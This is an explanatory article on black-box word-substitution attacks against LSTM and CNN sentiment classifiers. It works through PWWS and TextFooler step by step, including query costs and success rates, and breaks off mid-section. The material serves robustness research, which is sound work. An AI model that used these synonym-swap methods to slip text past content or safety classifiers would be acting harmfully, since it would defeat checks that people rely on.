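# Word-substitution attacks on LSTM and CNN sentiment classifiers, and how to measure the damage

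## The two classifiers, the review datasets and the attacker

A sentiment classifier is a program that predicts whether the opinion in a text, usually a review, is positive or negative. Companies run them on product reviews, survey answers and social media posts to find out what customers think. A word-substitution attack is an attempt to reverse the prediction by replacing a few words with near-synonyms, so that a person would still understand the text the same way.

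In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a film review from their data: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The network they had trained correctly labelled it negative. Their attack program, TextFooler, then changed three of the twelve words, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The same network labelled the new version positive.

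In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) changed their classifier's prediction by replacing one word in a review that called a film "funny as hell". The classifier originally gave the positive class a probability of 96.72%. After "funny" was replaced with "laughable", it gave the negative class a probability of 74.78%. The example is shaky because "laughable" is more often an insult than a compliment, so a reader might well agree with the new prediction.

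The network in both cases was a bidirectional long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a text one word at a time. The other frequent target in this literature is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects short phrases.

Neither the LSTM nor the CNN is the best sentiment classifier any more. Jin and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. On a set of single-sentence film reviews, it reached 85.8% accuracy, against 82.2% for the LSTM and 79.9% for the CNN. The gap was smaller on full-length film reviews (92.2% for BERT, 91.2% for the LSTM and 89.7% for the CNN), and on business reviews the LSTM was half a point ahead of BERT. These results are from 2019, and models far larger than BERT have been around for years.

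Researchers still test the old designs, in part for good reasons. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, attack a CNN and an LSTM alongside the newer language models DistilBERT and Qwen2.5, and they justify these targets by citing earlier studies that used similar ones. Shared targets make it easier to compare a new attack's results with older ones. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, argue that research on defences has concentrated on feed-forward and convolutional networks and neglected recurrent ones such as the LSTM. The CNN and LSTM are also simple enough that Bouri and Saoud can derive limits on how much the output changes when the input changes. Small networks also make large tests much easier to run. Chen and colleagues let each attack submit up to 1,000 texts to the classifier for every review, and they use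 1,000 reviews per test, so one attack on one classifier can take a million runs.

### The reviews

Four English datasets supply most of the sentiment results discussed here. All of them have two classes, positive and negative, with no neutral option.

MR contains single sentences from film reviews. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, extends MR with new labels and leaves out the neutral sentences. IMDB contains whole film reviews. Yelp contains whole reviews of businesses, where one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), which introduced the CNN most of these studies attack, used MR and SST-2.

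| Dataset | One item is | Size | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | a sentence | about 10,700 sentences | 20 (Kim; Jin and colleagues), 18 (Chen and colleagues) |
| SST-2 | a sentence | about 9,600 sentences | 19 (Kim), 8 (Chen and colleagues) |
| IMDB | a full review | 25,000 for training, 25,000 for testing | 215 (Jin and colleagues), 326 (Ren and colleagues) |
| Yelp | a full review | 560,000 for training, 38,000 for testing | 152 (Jin and colleagues), 133 (Chen and colleagues) |

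The average lengths differ more than one would expect for public datasets. For SST-2, Chen and colleagues' average of 8 words probably counts phrases as well as whole sentences. The treebank has labels for both, and they list 70,000 training items, far more than there are sentences. Kim also trained on both but scored only on sentences. For IMDB, the gap between 215 and 326 could come from how punctuation was handled or from cutting long reviews short, but that is a guess.

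Longer texts give an attacker more room. Five changed words are a quarter of a typical MR sentence, and a reader will probably notice that something is off. In a 215-word IMDB review, they are about 2% of the text. A long review also has many more words to try. Results on MR and IMDB therefore reflect rather different tasks, even when the attack and the classifier's design are the same.

### Words as vectors

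Both networks begin with an embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers called its word vector. The later layers compute only on these vectors. Most of the classifiers here start from GloVe, a published set of word vectors. Jin and colleagues used a version with 200 numbers per word, trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire text.

Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. This is useful, but it can mislead a sentiment classifier because words with opposite sentiment can occur in the same contexts. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in another pretrained set, word2vec, was "good". When Kim let the vectors change during training on SST-2, the nearest neighbours of "bad" became "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid". Some researchers train the vectors with the rest of the network in this way, while others, including Bouri and Saoud,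 keep them fixed.

When an attack replaces a word, it replaces one vector $v$ with another, $v'$, and only the difference $v' - v$ affects the classifier. In the code of TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking text classifiers, every word outside the vocabulary gets the same "unknown" vector. The network may therefore be unable to distinguish a rare synonym from any other unknown word, even when its meaning is clear to a reader.

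### The convolutional network

Kim's CNN slides a window along the text and scores each short run of words. Take a window of $h$ words starting at position $i$, and join their vectors end to end into one long vector $x_{i:i+h-1}$. A filter is a list of weights $w$ of the same length, plus a constant $b$. Its score for that window is

$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

where $f$ is usually the rectified linear function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A text of $n$ words has $n-h+1$ windows, so each filter produces that many scores. Max-pooling then keeps the largest and throws away the rest:

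$$\hat{c} = \max(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_{n-h+1})$$

Each filter thus contributes a single number, whatever the length of the text. A final layer takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class and converts the sums into probabilities.

The CNN that Jin and colleagues attacked has 100 filters of each of three widths (3, 4 and 5), so it reduces a review of any length to 300 numbers. With 200-dimensional vectors, a filter of width 3 has 600 weights and one of width 5 has 1,000, and the filters have about 240,000 weights in total. During training, dropout at a rate of 0.3 sets a random 30% of certain values to zero at each step, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one of them.

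In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) examined what filters detect in small CNNs trained on sentiment data. A filter's product with a window is the sum of its products with the separate words, so they could split each window's score into one part per word. In a network trained on electronics reviews, one filter's highest score among naturally occurring phrases was 6.42, for "still working perfect". "Still" contributed 1.58, "working" 1.22 and "perfect" 3.62.

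A phrase that doesn't score highest for any filter has no influence on the decision. Many phrases that do score highest don't matter either, because every filter has a highest-scoring phrase, even when all the scores are low. Jacovi and colleagues worked out a threshold for each filter and set the values below it to zero. On MR this removed roughly 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy went up slightly.

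### The bidirectional LSTM

An LSTM goes through the text word by word and carries two vectors along with it: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as storage, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is the output at position $t$. At each word it computes three gates from the new word vector $v_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

$$f_t = \sigma(\Theta_f v_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(\Theta_i v_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
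$$o_t = \sigma(\Theta_o v_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

The matrices $\Theta$ and $U$ and the constants $b$ are what the network learns. The function $\sigma$ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, so a gate works like a row of taps, one for each unit of the network. A fourth vector holds the new material that the current word offers for storage:

$$g_t = \tanh(\Theta_g v_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

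The two states then follow, with $\odot$ standing for multiplication entry by entry:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state the LSTM keeps, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state it passes to the hidden state.

A bidirectional LSTM runs two LSTMs with separate weights, one reading the text from first word to last and the other from last to first. There are two common ways to turn their hidden states into a prediction. One is to join the last forward state to the last backward state, which sits at the first word of the text, and feed the pair to the final layer. The other is to use max-pooling here as well, keeping the largest value each unit reaches anywhere in the text.

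Jin and colleagues give their LSTM one bidirectional layer of 150 hidden units, with the same GloVe vectors and dropout rate as their CNN. The 150 units could be the total for both directions or the number in each. In TextAttack's code, a setting of 150 produces 75 units in each direction. With 200-dimensional word vectors, that gives the recurrent layer about 166,000 weights, compared with about 421,000 if each direction has 150 units. The CNN has 240,000, so it is larger than the LSTM under the first reading and smaller under the second.

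Other published pairs differ much more. The TextAttack entries, here and in TextAttack's *Word CNN for Classification*, are the code's default settings.

| Source | CNN filters | LSTM units | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | widths 3, 4, 5; 100 of each | 150 | GloVe, 200 numbers |
| Ren and colleagues | width 3 only; 250 | 64 in each direction | 50 numbers (CNN), 128 (LSTM) |
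| Bouri and Saoud | widths 3, 4, 5; 128 of each | 64 | GloVe, 300 numbers, fixed |
| TextAttack | widths 3, 4, 5; 150 of each | 75 in each direction | GloVe, trainable |

By default, TextAttack sets dropout to zero for a single-layer LSTM but keeps the CNN's rate at 0.3. For both networks, it also cuts off every text at 128 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which would remove a large part of an average IMDB review. Changes an attacker makes beyond that point cannot affect the classifier's output.

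These choices can change which design is more accurate on unaltered text. On IMDB, Jin and colleagues' LSTM was more accurate than their CNN, at 91.2% against 89.7%. Ren and colleagues' CNN was more accurate than their LSTM, at 86.6% against 84.9%, and Bouri and Saoud's CNN was narrowly more accurate than their LSTM, at 89.7% against 89.1%. CNNs and LSTMs are families of classifiers, so a result for one member may not hold for another.

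### How far one substitution travels

When an attacker replaces one word in the input to a CNN with widths 3, 4 and 5, the change affects at most three windows of width 3, four of width 4 and five of width 5, or 12 in total. Words near the ends of the text lie in fewer windows, and in TextAttack's version, which adds no padding, the first word lies in only three. A 215-word review has 636 windows, so one substitution affects under 2% of them. In a 20-word sentence, which has 51 windows, one substitution can affect almost a quarter. The twelve-word review about contrived situations has 27 windows, and its three replacements affect 20 of them.

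A substitution that touches a window may not change the prediction, because max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score. For a given filter, let $M$ be the highest score among the untouched windows, and let $A$ and $A'$ be the highest scores among the touched windows before and after the substitution. The pooled value goes from $\max(M, A)$ to $\max(M, A')$. If $A$ and $A'$ are both below $M$, the pooled value stays at $M$. It can change only if the substitution touches the highest-scoring window or raises another touched window's score above it.

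The filter from Jacovi and colleagues shows both cases. Suppose a review contains "still working perfect", at 6.42, and somebody replaces "perfect" with "invaluable". That word scores 4.19 in the third position where "perfect" scored 3.62, so the phrase rises to 6.99 and the pooled value rises with it. Now suppose the review also contains "works - perfect", which scores 5.78, and the attacker goes after "works" instead. The best word in the entire vocabulary for that position is "saves", and it would lift the phrase only to 6.39. No replacement for "works" can make that phrase the winner while "still working perfect" stands. (The same word also sits in neighbouring windows, where it meets different weights, so the attacker isn't entirely out of options.)

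If a swap changes none of the pooled values, the CNN returns exactly the same probabilities as before. An attacker watching those probabilities learns little except that the swap was useless.

Jacovi and colleagues also found a weakness that an attacker might exploit. For each filter, they worked out the highest-scoring combination of words in the vocabulary, whether or not anyone would write it. The best phrases in real text scored 30% lower on average. So ordinary writing doesn't reach a filter's highest scores, and training does little to constrain the network's behavior in that range. Replacing words produces unusual combinations, such as "impossibly engineered circumstances", but Jacovi and colleagues did not test whether near-synonyms alone can push a filter far into that range.

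In the LSTM, the same substitution has a much wider effect, because it can alter a state at every position in the text. A change at position $t$ alters the forward state at $t$, which feeds into the state at $t+1$, and so on to the end of the text. The backward states change from $t$ down to position 1. In a text of $n$ words, the swap can therefore alter $n-t+1$ forward states and $t$ backward states, a total of $n+1$ wherever the word stands. In the twelve-word review, replacing "contrived", the sixth word, can alter seven forward states and six backward ones.

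How strong the change still is when it arrives depends heavily on what the network has learned. Along the most direct route, the cell state, each step multiplies the change by the forget gate's value. If that value stays at 0.9, about 0.5% of the change is left after 50 words, compared with about 60% at 0.99. These figures are only a rough guide, because the change also travels through the hidden states and the gates themselves.

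Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, measured something close to this. They trained bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB reviews of more than 100 words and computed the gradient at each position, which is how strongly the training error responds to a small change in the hidden state there. In the network that uses only the two final states, the gradient in the middle of the text had dropped to around one millionth after the first 500 reviews. It recovered with more training, but with only 1,000 training reviews the network reached nearly 100% training accuracy before the gradient had recovered much. In effect, the network had learned to classify from the first and last few words. The networks with pooling had almost the same gradient at every position.

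A second experiment had a similar result. Maini and colleagues took trained networks and padded the test reviews with random sentences from Wikipedia, which should be irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. The LSTM without pooling performed worse with padding at both ends of the review than with padding at only one end. The padding affected the max-pooled LSTM much less.

None of this involved synonyms, so applying it to attacks is an inference. But it suggests that when an LSTM uses only its final states, a swap near the beginning or end of a long review will often have more effect than one in the middle. Position should matter less in a max-pooled LSTM, such as TextAttack's. The CNN's max-pooling rule partly applies there too. If a forward unit reaches its maximum before the swapped word, the pooled value changes only if a later state exceeds that maximum.

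A substitution affects only the windows that contain the word in the CNN, but it can affect every state in the LSTM. This difference in architecture doesn't establish which classifier is easier to fool. The changes to the LSTM's states may be too small to matter, while a swap inside a winning window of the CNN reaches the final layer without fading. The attacker also chooses which words to replace, so a CNN's prediction might survive nearly every possible swap in a 215-word review and still change after the two or three that hit the right phrases. The first large test did little to separate the two classifiers, since TextFooler cut both to below 4% accuracy on MR, IMDB and Yelp.

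### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

The target classifier (many papers call it the victim model) is the classifier under attack. The attacks here are black-box, meaning the attacker sees the target classifier's outputs but never its weights or gradients. In Jin and colleagues' set-up, the attacker doesn't know the architecture or the training data either.

The attacker sees the classifier's output at one of two levels of detail. With score access, which the papers call the soft-label setting, the attacker sees the probability that the classifier gives to each class. With label-only access, or the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class. If swapping a word lowers the probability of the positive class from 97% to 88%, an attacker with score access knows that the swap helped. An attacker with label-only access sees "positive" both times and can't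 tell whether it did.

A query is one text that the attacker submits to the target classifier. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for each attacked text.

A constraint is a rule that an altered text must satisfy to count. Chen and colleagues, for example, accept an altered text only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the classifier's prediction is now wrong;
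- the perturbation rate, meaning the share of words that the attack changed, is at most 10%;
- the similarity to the original, as a separate sentence-comparison model scores it, is at least 0.9;
- the attack has used no more than 1,000 queries.

Such rules restrict attacks on short texts much more. A 10% limit allows 21 changed words in a 215-word review and two in a 20-word sentence. It would allow one in the twelve-word review from Jin and colleagues, where TextFooler changed three, so that attack would not count as a success under the later rules.

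An attack succeeds if it flips the predicted label, however low the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Bouri and Saoud give the example of a review of a comedy about funeral directors, which the classifier first scored as 71.06% positive. After five replacements in about 130 words, including "felicitations" for "congratulations", the classifier scored it as 50.75% negative.

Three measures summarise the outcome of an attack on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the target classifier gets right. After-attack accuracy, which Bouri and Saoud call accuracy under attack, is the share of all test texts that it still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct texts that the attack turns into errors. It excludes texts that the classifier already got wrong, since the attacker doesn't need to change them.

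## Attacks that rank the words and replace them in order

An attacker cannot try every possible rewording of a review. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) state that a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion.

PWWS and TextFooler, both from 2019, estimate how much each word matters to the target classifier, rank the words, and replace them one at a time in that order until the prediction changes. Both attacks are greedy, meaning that they take the best-looking step each time and never undo one. Both need access to the classifier's scores.

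Researchers still test new work against these two attacks. *RTD-Guard* (2026) proposes a way to detect altered texts and tests it on four attacks, including both of these. Bouri and Saoud test their defence against PWWS on the LSTM and CNN, and against TextFooler on BERT.

### PWWS

Ren and colleagues designed probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) to measure, for each word in a review, how far the best available substitute would lower the probability of the correct class and how far that probability falls when the word is hidden.

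The candidates come from WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms. If the word is a named entity, such as a person or a place, the attack also adds as a candidate the most frequent entity of the same type that never appears in texts of the correct class.

The attack then submits one altered review for each candidate and keeps the substitute that does the most damage. If $y$ is the correct class, $L_i$ the set of candidates for word $i$, and $x_{i \to w'}$ the review with word $i$ replaced by $w'$, the largest fall is

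$$\Delta P_i^* = \max_{w' \in L_i}\left[P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{i \to w'})\right]$$

The second measurement is the word's saliency. The attack puts an "unknown" marker in the word's place, giving the masked review $\hat{x}_i$, and records

$$S_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \hat{x}_i)$$

A softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, and the score that sets the order is the weight times the fall:

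$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

PWWS sorts the words by $H_i$, highest first, and replaces them in that order with their chosen substitutes. It checks the prediction after each replacement and stops when the label changes. If it runs out of words first, the attack fails.

PWWS chooses all the substitutes on the unaltered review, so it doesn't check whether the best replacement for the fifth word is still the best once the first four have changed.

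### A short review worked through

An imaginary classifier gives the invented review "The story is charming and beautifully filmed" a 90% probability of being positive. The attack finds two candidates each for "story", "charming" and "filmed", one for "beautifully", and none for the other three words. Masking "the" or "is" does not change the probability, and masking "and" lowers it by 0.01. The table gives the figures for the other four words.

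| Word | Probability when masked | Saliency | Best substitute | Probability with substitute | Fall | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| story | 0.88 | 0.02 | narrative | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.132 | 0.008 |
| charming | 0.55 | 0.35 | wizardly | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.184 | 0.018 |
| beautifully | 0.70 | 0.20 | attractively | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| filmed | 0.86 | 0.04 | taped | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.135 | 0.034 |

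The weight for "beautifully" is $e^{0.20}$ divided by 7.71, the sum of the same expression over all seven words. This gives 0.158, and multiplying it by the fall of 0.24 gives 0.038.

The attack replaces "beautifully" first. Substituting "attractively" lowers the probability of a positive label to 0.66, so the label is still positive. The attack then replaces "filmed" with "taped". If the two drops in probability add up, the probability falls to 0.41, the label changes to negative, and the attack stops with the sentence "The story is charming and attractively taped".

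Ranking by saliency alone would have put "charming" first, because the classifier relies on it most, but neither candidate replacement for it does much harm. Ranking by the fall alone would have put "filmed" first. The falls for "filmed" and "beautifully" were almost equal, so the softmax weight put "beautifully" ahead.

The weight has a limited effect on the order of replacement. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so two words in the same review can differ in saliency by at most 1, and one word's weight can be at most $e$ (about 2.7) times another's. If one word's best substitute lowers the probability three times as much as another's, the attack will replace that word before the other, whatever their saliencies are.

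The attack used 16 queries: one for the original review, seven for the masked versions, seven for the candidates and one for the version with two replacements. The version with only "attractively" needed no extra query because the attack had already tested it. In general, PWWS masks every word and tests every candidate for every word before it makes its first replacement.

### How much the order matters to PWWS

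Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with two attacks that choose substitutes by the same rule but go through the words in a different order. On IMDB, these were the average shares of words that each attack replaced:

| Order of replacement | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| As the words stand in the text | 15.1% | 4.3% |
| By saliency alone | 14.4% | 4.7% |
| By the PWWS score | 3.8% | 3.4% |

PWWS also lowered accuracy the most, to below 6% for both networks. Sorting by saliency did barely better than replacing words in reading order for the CNN, and slightly worse for the LSTM. Most of PWWS's advantage therefore seems to come from testing the substitutes before choosing the order. The comparison doesn't include an attack that sorts by the fall in probability alone, so it can't show whether the saliency weight adds anything.

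The order of replacement mattered far more for the CNN than for the LSTM. The comparison used only one network of each kind, so the difference could be due to the particular training run.

Some successful one-word substitutions are less impressive because they change the meaning of the text. PWWS changed "a great show" to "a big show", and the prediction of the LSTM or CNN under attack went from 59.56% positive to 87.76% negative. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, which lists them for every sense of a word, and doesn't check whether the sense fits the sentence.

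The named-entity rule is worse. One example review pans a film and contains the words "i gave this movie 1/10". PWWS replaced all or part of the rating with "7", and the CNN's prediction went from 82.77% negative to 89.77% positive. The entity rule almost certainly produced this replacement, since 7 isn't a synonym of 10. If the whole rating became 7, a human reader would also have good reason to change their judgment of the review.

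TextAttack leaves this rule out of its version of PWWS because the rule needs the full dataset and the correct labels in advance, which is more than a black-box attacker should have. Results from TextAttack's PWWS, including those in *RTD-Guard*, therefore come from a somewhat different attack than the 2019 original.

### TextFooler

Jin and colleagues do the ranking first and look for substitutes only when a word's turn comes. TextFooler works like this:

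1. Query the original review, then delete each word in turn and query what is left. A word's importance is the fall in the probability of the correct class.
2. Sort the words by importance and discard the stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the next word on the list, find up to 50 nearest neighbours among a special set of word vectors, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)
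4. Drop any neighbour that is a different part of speech. Put each of the others into the review and drop it if a separate sentence-comparison model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores the new version as too dissimilar.
5. Query the versions that remain. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that leaves the correct class with the lowest probability, provided it lowers it at all, and go back to step 3.

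Step 3 uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary vectors are unsuitable because they can place "good" very close to "bad".

The importance score in step 1 has an extra term for words whose deletion changes the label. Jin and colleagues add the rise in the probability of the new label to the fall in that of the old one. In sentiment analysis with two classes, the rise and the fall are equal, so the score doubles. The doubling can't change the ranking, because these words already have the highest scores. Only their deletion takes the probability of the correct class below 50%.

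TextFooler doesn't replace stop words, and the list that TextAttack takes from the public TextFooler code includes "not", "no", "never", "nothing" and "but". TextFooler therefore can't reverse a review's meaning by changing its negations.

Unlike PWWS, TextFooler tests each substitute in the review with the earlier replacements already made, so it can account for how they combine. But it never revises the order in which it replaces words. It sets that order by deleting each word, which measures what the word contributes but not what a substitute might do. In the invented review, TextFooler would have ranked "filmed" third because hiding it lowered the score by only 0.04, even though replacing it with "taped" lowered the score by 0.25.

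According to the notes in TextAttack's code, the released TextFooler program used a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 for words, not the 0.7 given in the paper, so it accepted looser synonyms. The program also failed to divide an angle by $\pi$ in its sentence check, which made a nominal threshold of 0.5 as strict as one of about 0.84.

The sentence check is also weaker than it looks because it compares each new version with the previous altered version rather than the original review, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. TextAttack's version compares only a 15-word window around the change and skips the check for texts shorter than that, so the twelve-word review about contrived situations would get no sentence check.

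### What TextFooler did to the two classifiers

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. The clean accuracies below are for these samples, so they differ slightly from those on the full test sets.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Perturbation rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | CNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
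| MR | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | CNN | 93.8% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 487 |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |

These results did much to make TextFooler a standard test. On IMDB, it reduced the CNN's accuracy to 0% and the LSTM's to 0.3%. BERT remained more accurate under attack, but still lost at least 74 percentage points on every dataset.

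The CNN and the LSTM differ more in how many words TextFooler had to change. In an IMDB review of average length, it changed about 7 or 8 words for the CNN and 11 for the LSTM. On Yelp it changed about 13 words for the CNN and 16 for the LSTM, even though Yelp reviews are shorter. On MR it changed about three words for each model.

TextFooler's permissive rules also explain much of the near-total collapse in accuracy. Yoo and colleagues ran the same kind of deletion ranking against another LSTM, with candidates from the same kind of word vectors, but they required similarity scores of at least 0.9 for both the word and the whole text. Their attack succeeded on 49.1% of Yelp reviews and 36.2% of MR sentences. TextFooler's success rates, calculated from the table above, are 97.8% and 96.2%. The networks were trained separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is far too large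 to be explained by chance variation in training.

### The price of a ranking

Deletion ranking takes about one query per word because an attacker who sees only probabilities has to test each deletion separately. A 215-word review therefore takes 216 queries, including one for the original, before the attack replaces any words. An attacker who could see the gradients could estimate the effect of every word from a single pass through the network.

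Subtracting the ranking queries from TextFooler's total gives a rough count of the queries used to test replacements. Attacking the CNN on IMDB took 524 queries on average, about 215 of them for ranking. The other 309 come to roughly 41 per changed word, which makes sense if each word has up to 50 candidates and the filters remove some. Ranking took about 41% of the queries on IMDB but only 16% on MR, where the sentences are short and most queries test substitutes.

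PWWS uses more queries because it tests candidates even for words it never replaces, but it can succeed with fewer replacements. Suppose an attack ranks the words of the invented review by deletion, gets the same falls as from masking, and uses the same candidates. It would replace "charming", "beautifully" and "filmed", in that order, with 13 queries. PWWS needed 16 queries but replaced only two words.

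The difference in query counts is much larger on long reviews. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports that PWWS used an average of 1,498 queries per successful attack against DistilBERT on IMDB reviews. PWWS succeeded every time and changed only 5% of the words, but under Chen and colleagues' limit of 1,000 queries, it would often run out of queries before making its first replacement.

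The most thorough greedy attack tests every substitute for every remaining word again after each replacement and takes the best, instead of ranking the words in advance. Yoo and colleagues estimate that it needs on the order of $W^2 T$ queries, compared with $WT$ for an attack that ranks once. They ran both kinds against an LSTM with unlimited queries and the same candidates and constraints. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack. HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units, supplied a looser set of substitutes than WordNet.

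| Order | Yelp, WordNet | Yelp, HowNet | MR, WordNet | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 80.0%; 982 | 98.2%; 2,611 | 74.2%; 59 | 87.6%; 187 |
| PWWS score | 77.8%; 361 | 97.3%; 1,212 | 73.4%; 68 | 86.2%; 203 |
| Deletion | 75.3%; 205 | 95.2%; 230 | 72.0%; 35 | 80.2%; 50 |
| Random | 74.6%; 98 | 88.3%; 217 | 71.8%; 22 | 68.0%; 40 |

On Yelp, ranking by deletion lowers the success rate by 3 to 5 points compared with the full greedy attack and saves about 80% to 90% of the queries. On MR, the full greedy attack uses so few queries that ranking saves little with WordNet. PWWS used more queries there than the full greedy attack and succeeded less often. One reason for the extra queries is that Yoo and colleagues' version of PWWS tests the candidates once to rank the words and again when it replaces them, which the original doesn't do.

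Surprisingly, attacking words in random order with WordNet substitutes came within a point of deletion ranking and used fewer queries. Jin and colleagues had earlier found what looks like the opposite. When they made TextFooler pick words at random, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%.

The two experiments set different limits on the attack. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words changed, so a random attack got about three tries per sentence and usually missed the words that mattered. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or had gone through all the words, so it eventually reached the important ones. A good order mostly reduces the number of words an attack has to change, and whether it also raises the success rate depends on whether the evaluator limits that number. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*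 (2021) found the same trade-off, in that a random order saved queries but produced worse altered texts.

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) adapts binary search to find the important words with fewer queries. The method deletes each half of the review in turn and keeps the half whose deletion most reduces the classifier's confidence in its original label. It then splits that half the same way until one word is left. With two queries per split, this takes about $2\log_2 n$ queries, or 16 for a 215-word review. In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with the language model ALBERT as the target, the method averaged 17.2 queries to find the first word and 57 to find the first ten, compared with 230.6 for deletion ranking.

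Binary search often finds different words from the deletion ranking. In 583 of those 1,000 reviews, the top word in the deletion ranking wasn't among the first ten that binary search found. Half a review can contain both praise and complaints, and deleting them together may hide the effect of each.

Ghosh and Rusert also attacked an LSTM, with WordNet substitutes and a limit of 15 replaced words:

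| Dataset | Clean accuracy | After attack, deletion ranking | After attack, binary search | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 94.7% | 10.9% | 32.2% | 181 and 119 |
| IMDB | 84.8% | 25.4% | 52.9% | 274 and 136 |

On IMDB, the LSTM's accuracy under attack was about twice as high when the attack used half as many queries. An evaluator who used only the attack with fewer queries would judge the same network to be much more robust.

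### Why taking the best next word works so well

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Even so, attacks in which each replacement is chosen without planning the later ones do well.

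Their answer is diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by replacing only words in the set $S$. The function $f$ is submodular if adding a word to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$f(A \cup \{s\}) - f(A) \geq f(B \cup \{s\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } s \notin B$$

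Letting the attacker replace more words can never lower $f$, because the attacker can leave them unchanged. For functions with both properties, a classic result guarantees that the full greedy method achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in the score when the attacker may replace up to $m$ words.

If the best $m$ words would together raise the score by $G$, then under diminishing returns at least one of them must raise it by $G/m$ or more by itself. The greedy method picks a word that raises the score at least as much, so its first step closes at least $1/m$ of the gap to the score those $m$ words would reach. The same argument applies to the gap left after each step, so after $m$ steps the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m G$, which is always less than $G/e$.

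Lei and colleagues then show that two simplified text classifiers are submodular. One is a CNN with max-pooling. Suppose a filter's highest score is 2 and a replacement would create a score of 5 somewhere else. That replacement would raise the pooled value by 3. If an earlier replacement had raised the maximum to 4, the same replacement would add only 1. The weighted sum of many filters' pooled values is also submodular, as long as no weight is negative.

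The theorem needs several assumptions:

- the windows don't overlap;
- every weight in the final layer is zero or positive;
- no allowed replacement lowers any filter's score;
- the network has no dropout and no softmax at the end.

The other classifier is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. At each word it computes $h_t = \phi(w h_{t-1} + m \cdot v_{t-1} + b)$, where $v_{t-1}$ is the incoming word vector. Its output is the last state times a constant. The theorem requires $w$ and that constant to be positive, and $\phi$ to be non-decreasing and concave. Pushing the state up at one word then leaves it on a flatter part of the curve, so a further push at another word has less effect.

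### Where real classifiers break the assumptions

The CNNs that researchers attack break every one of the conditions on the list. Their windows overlap, for a start.

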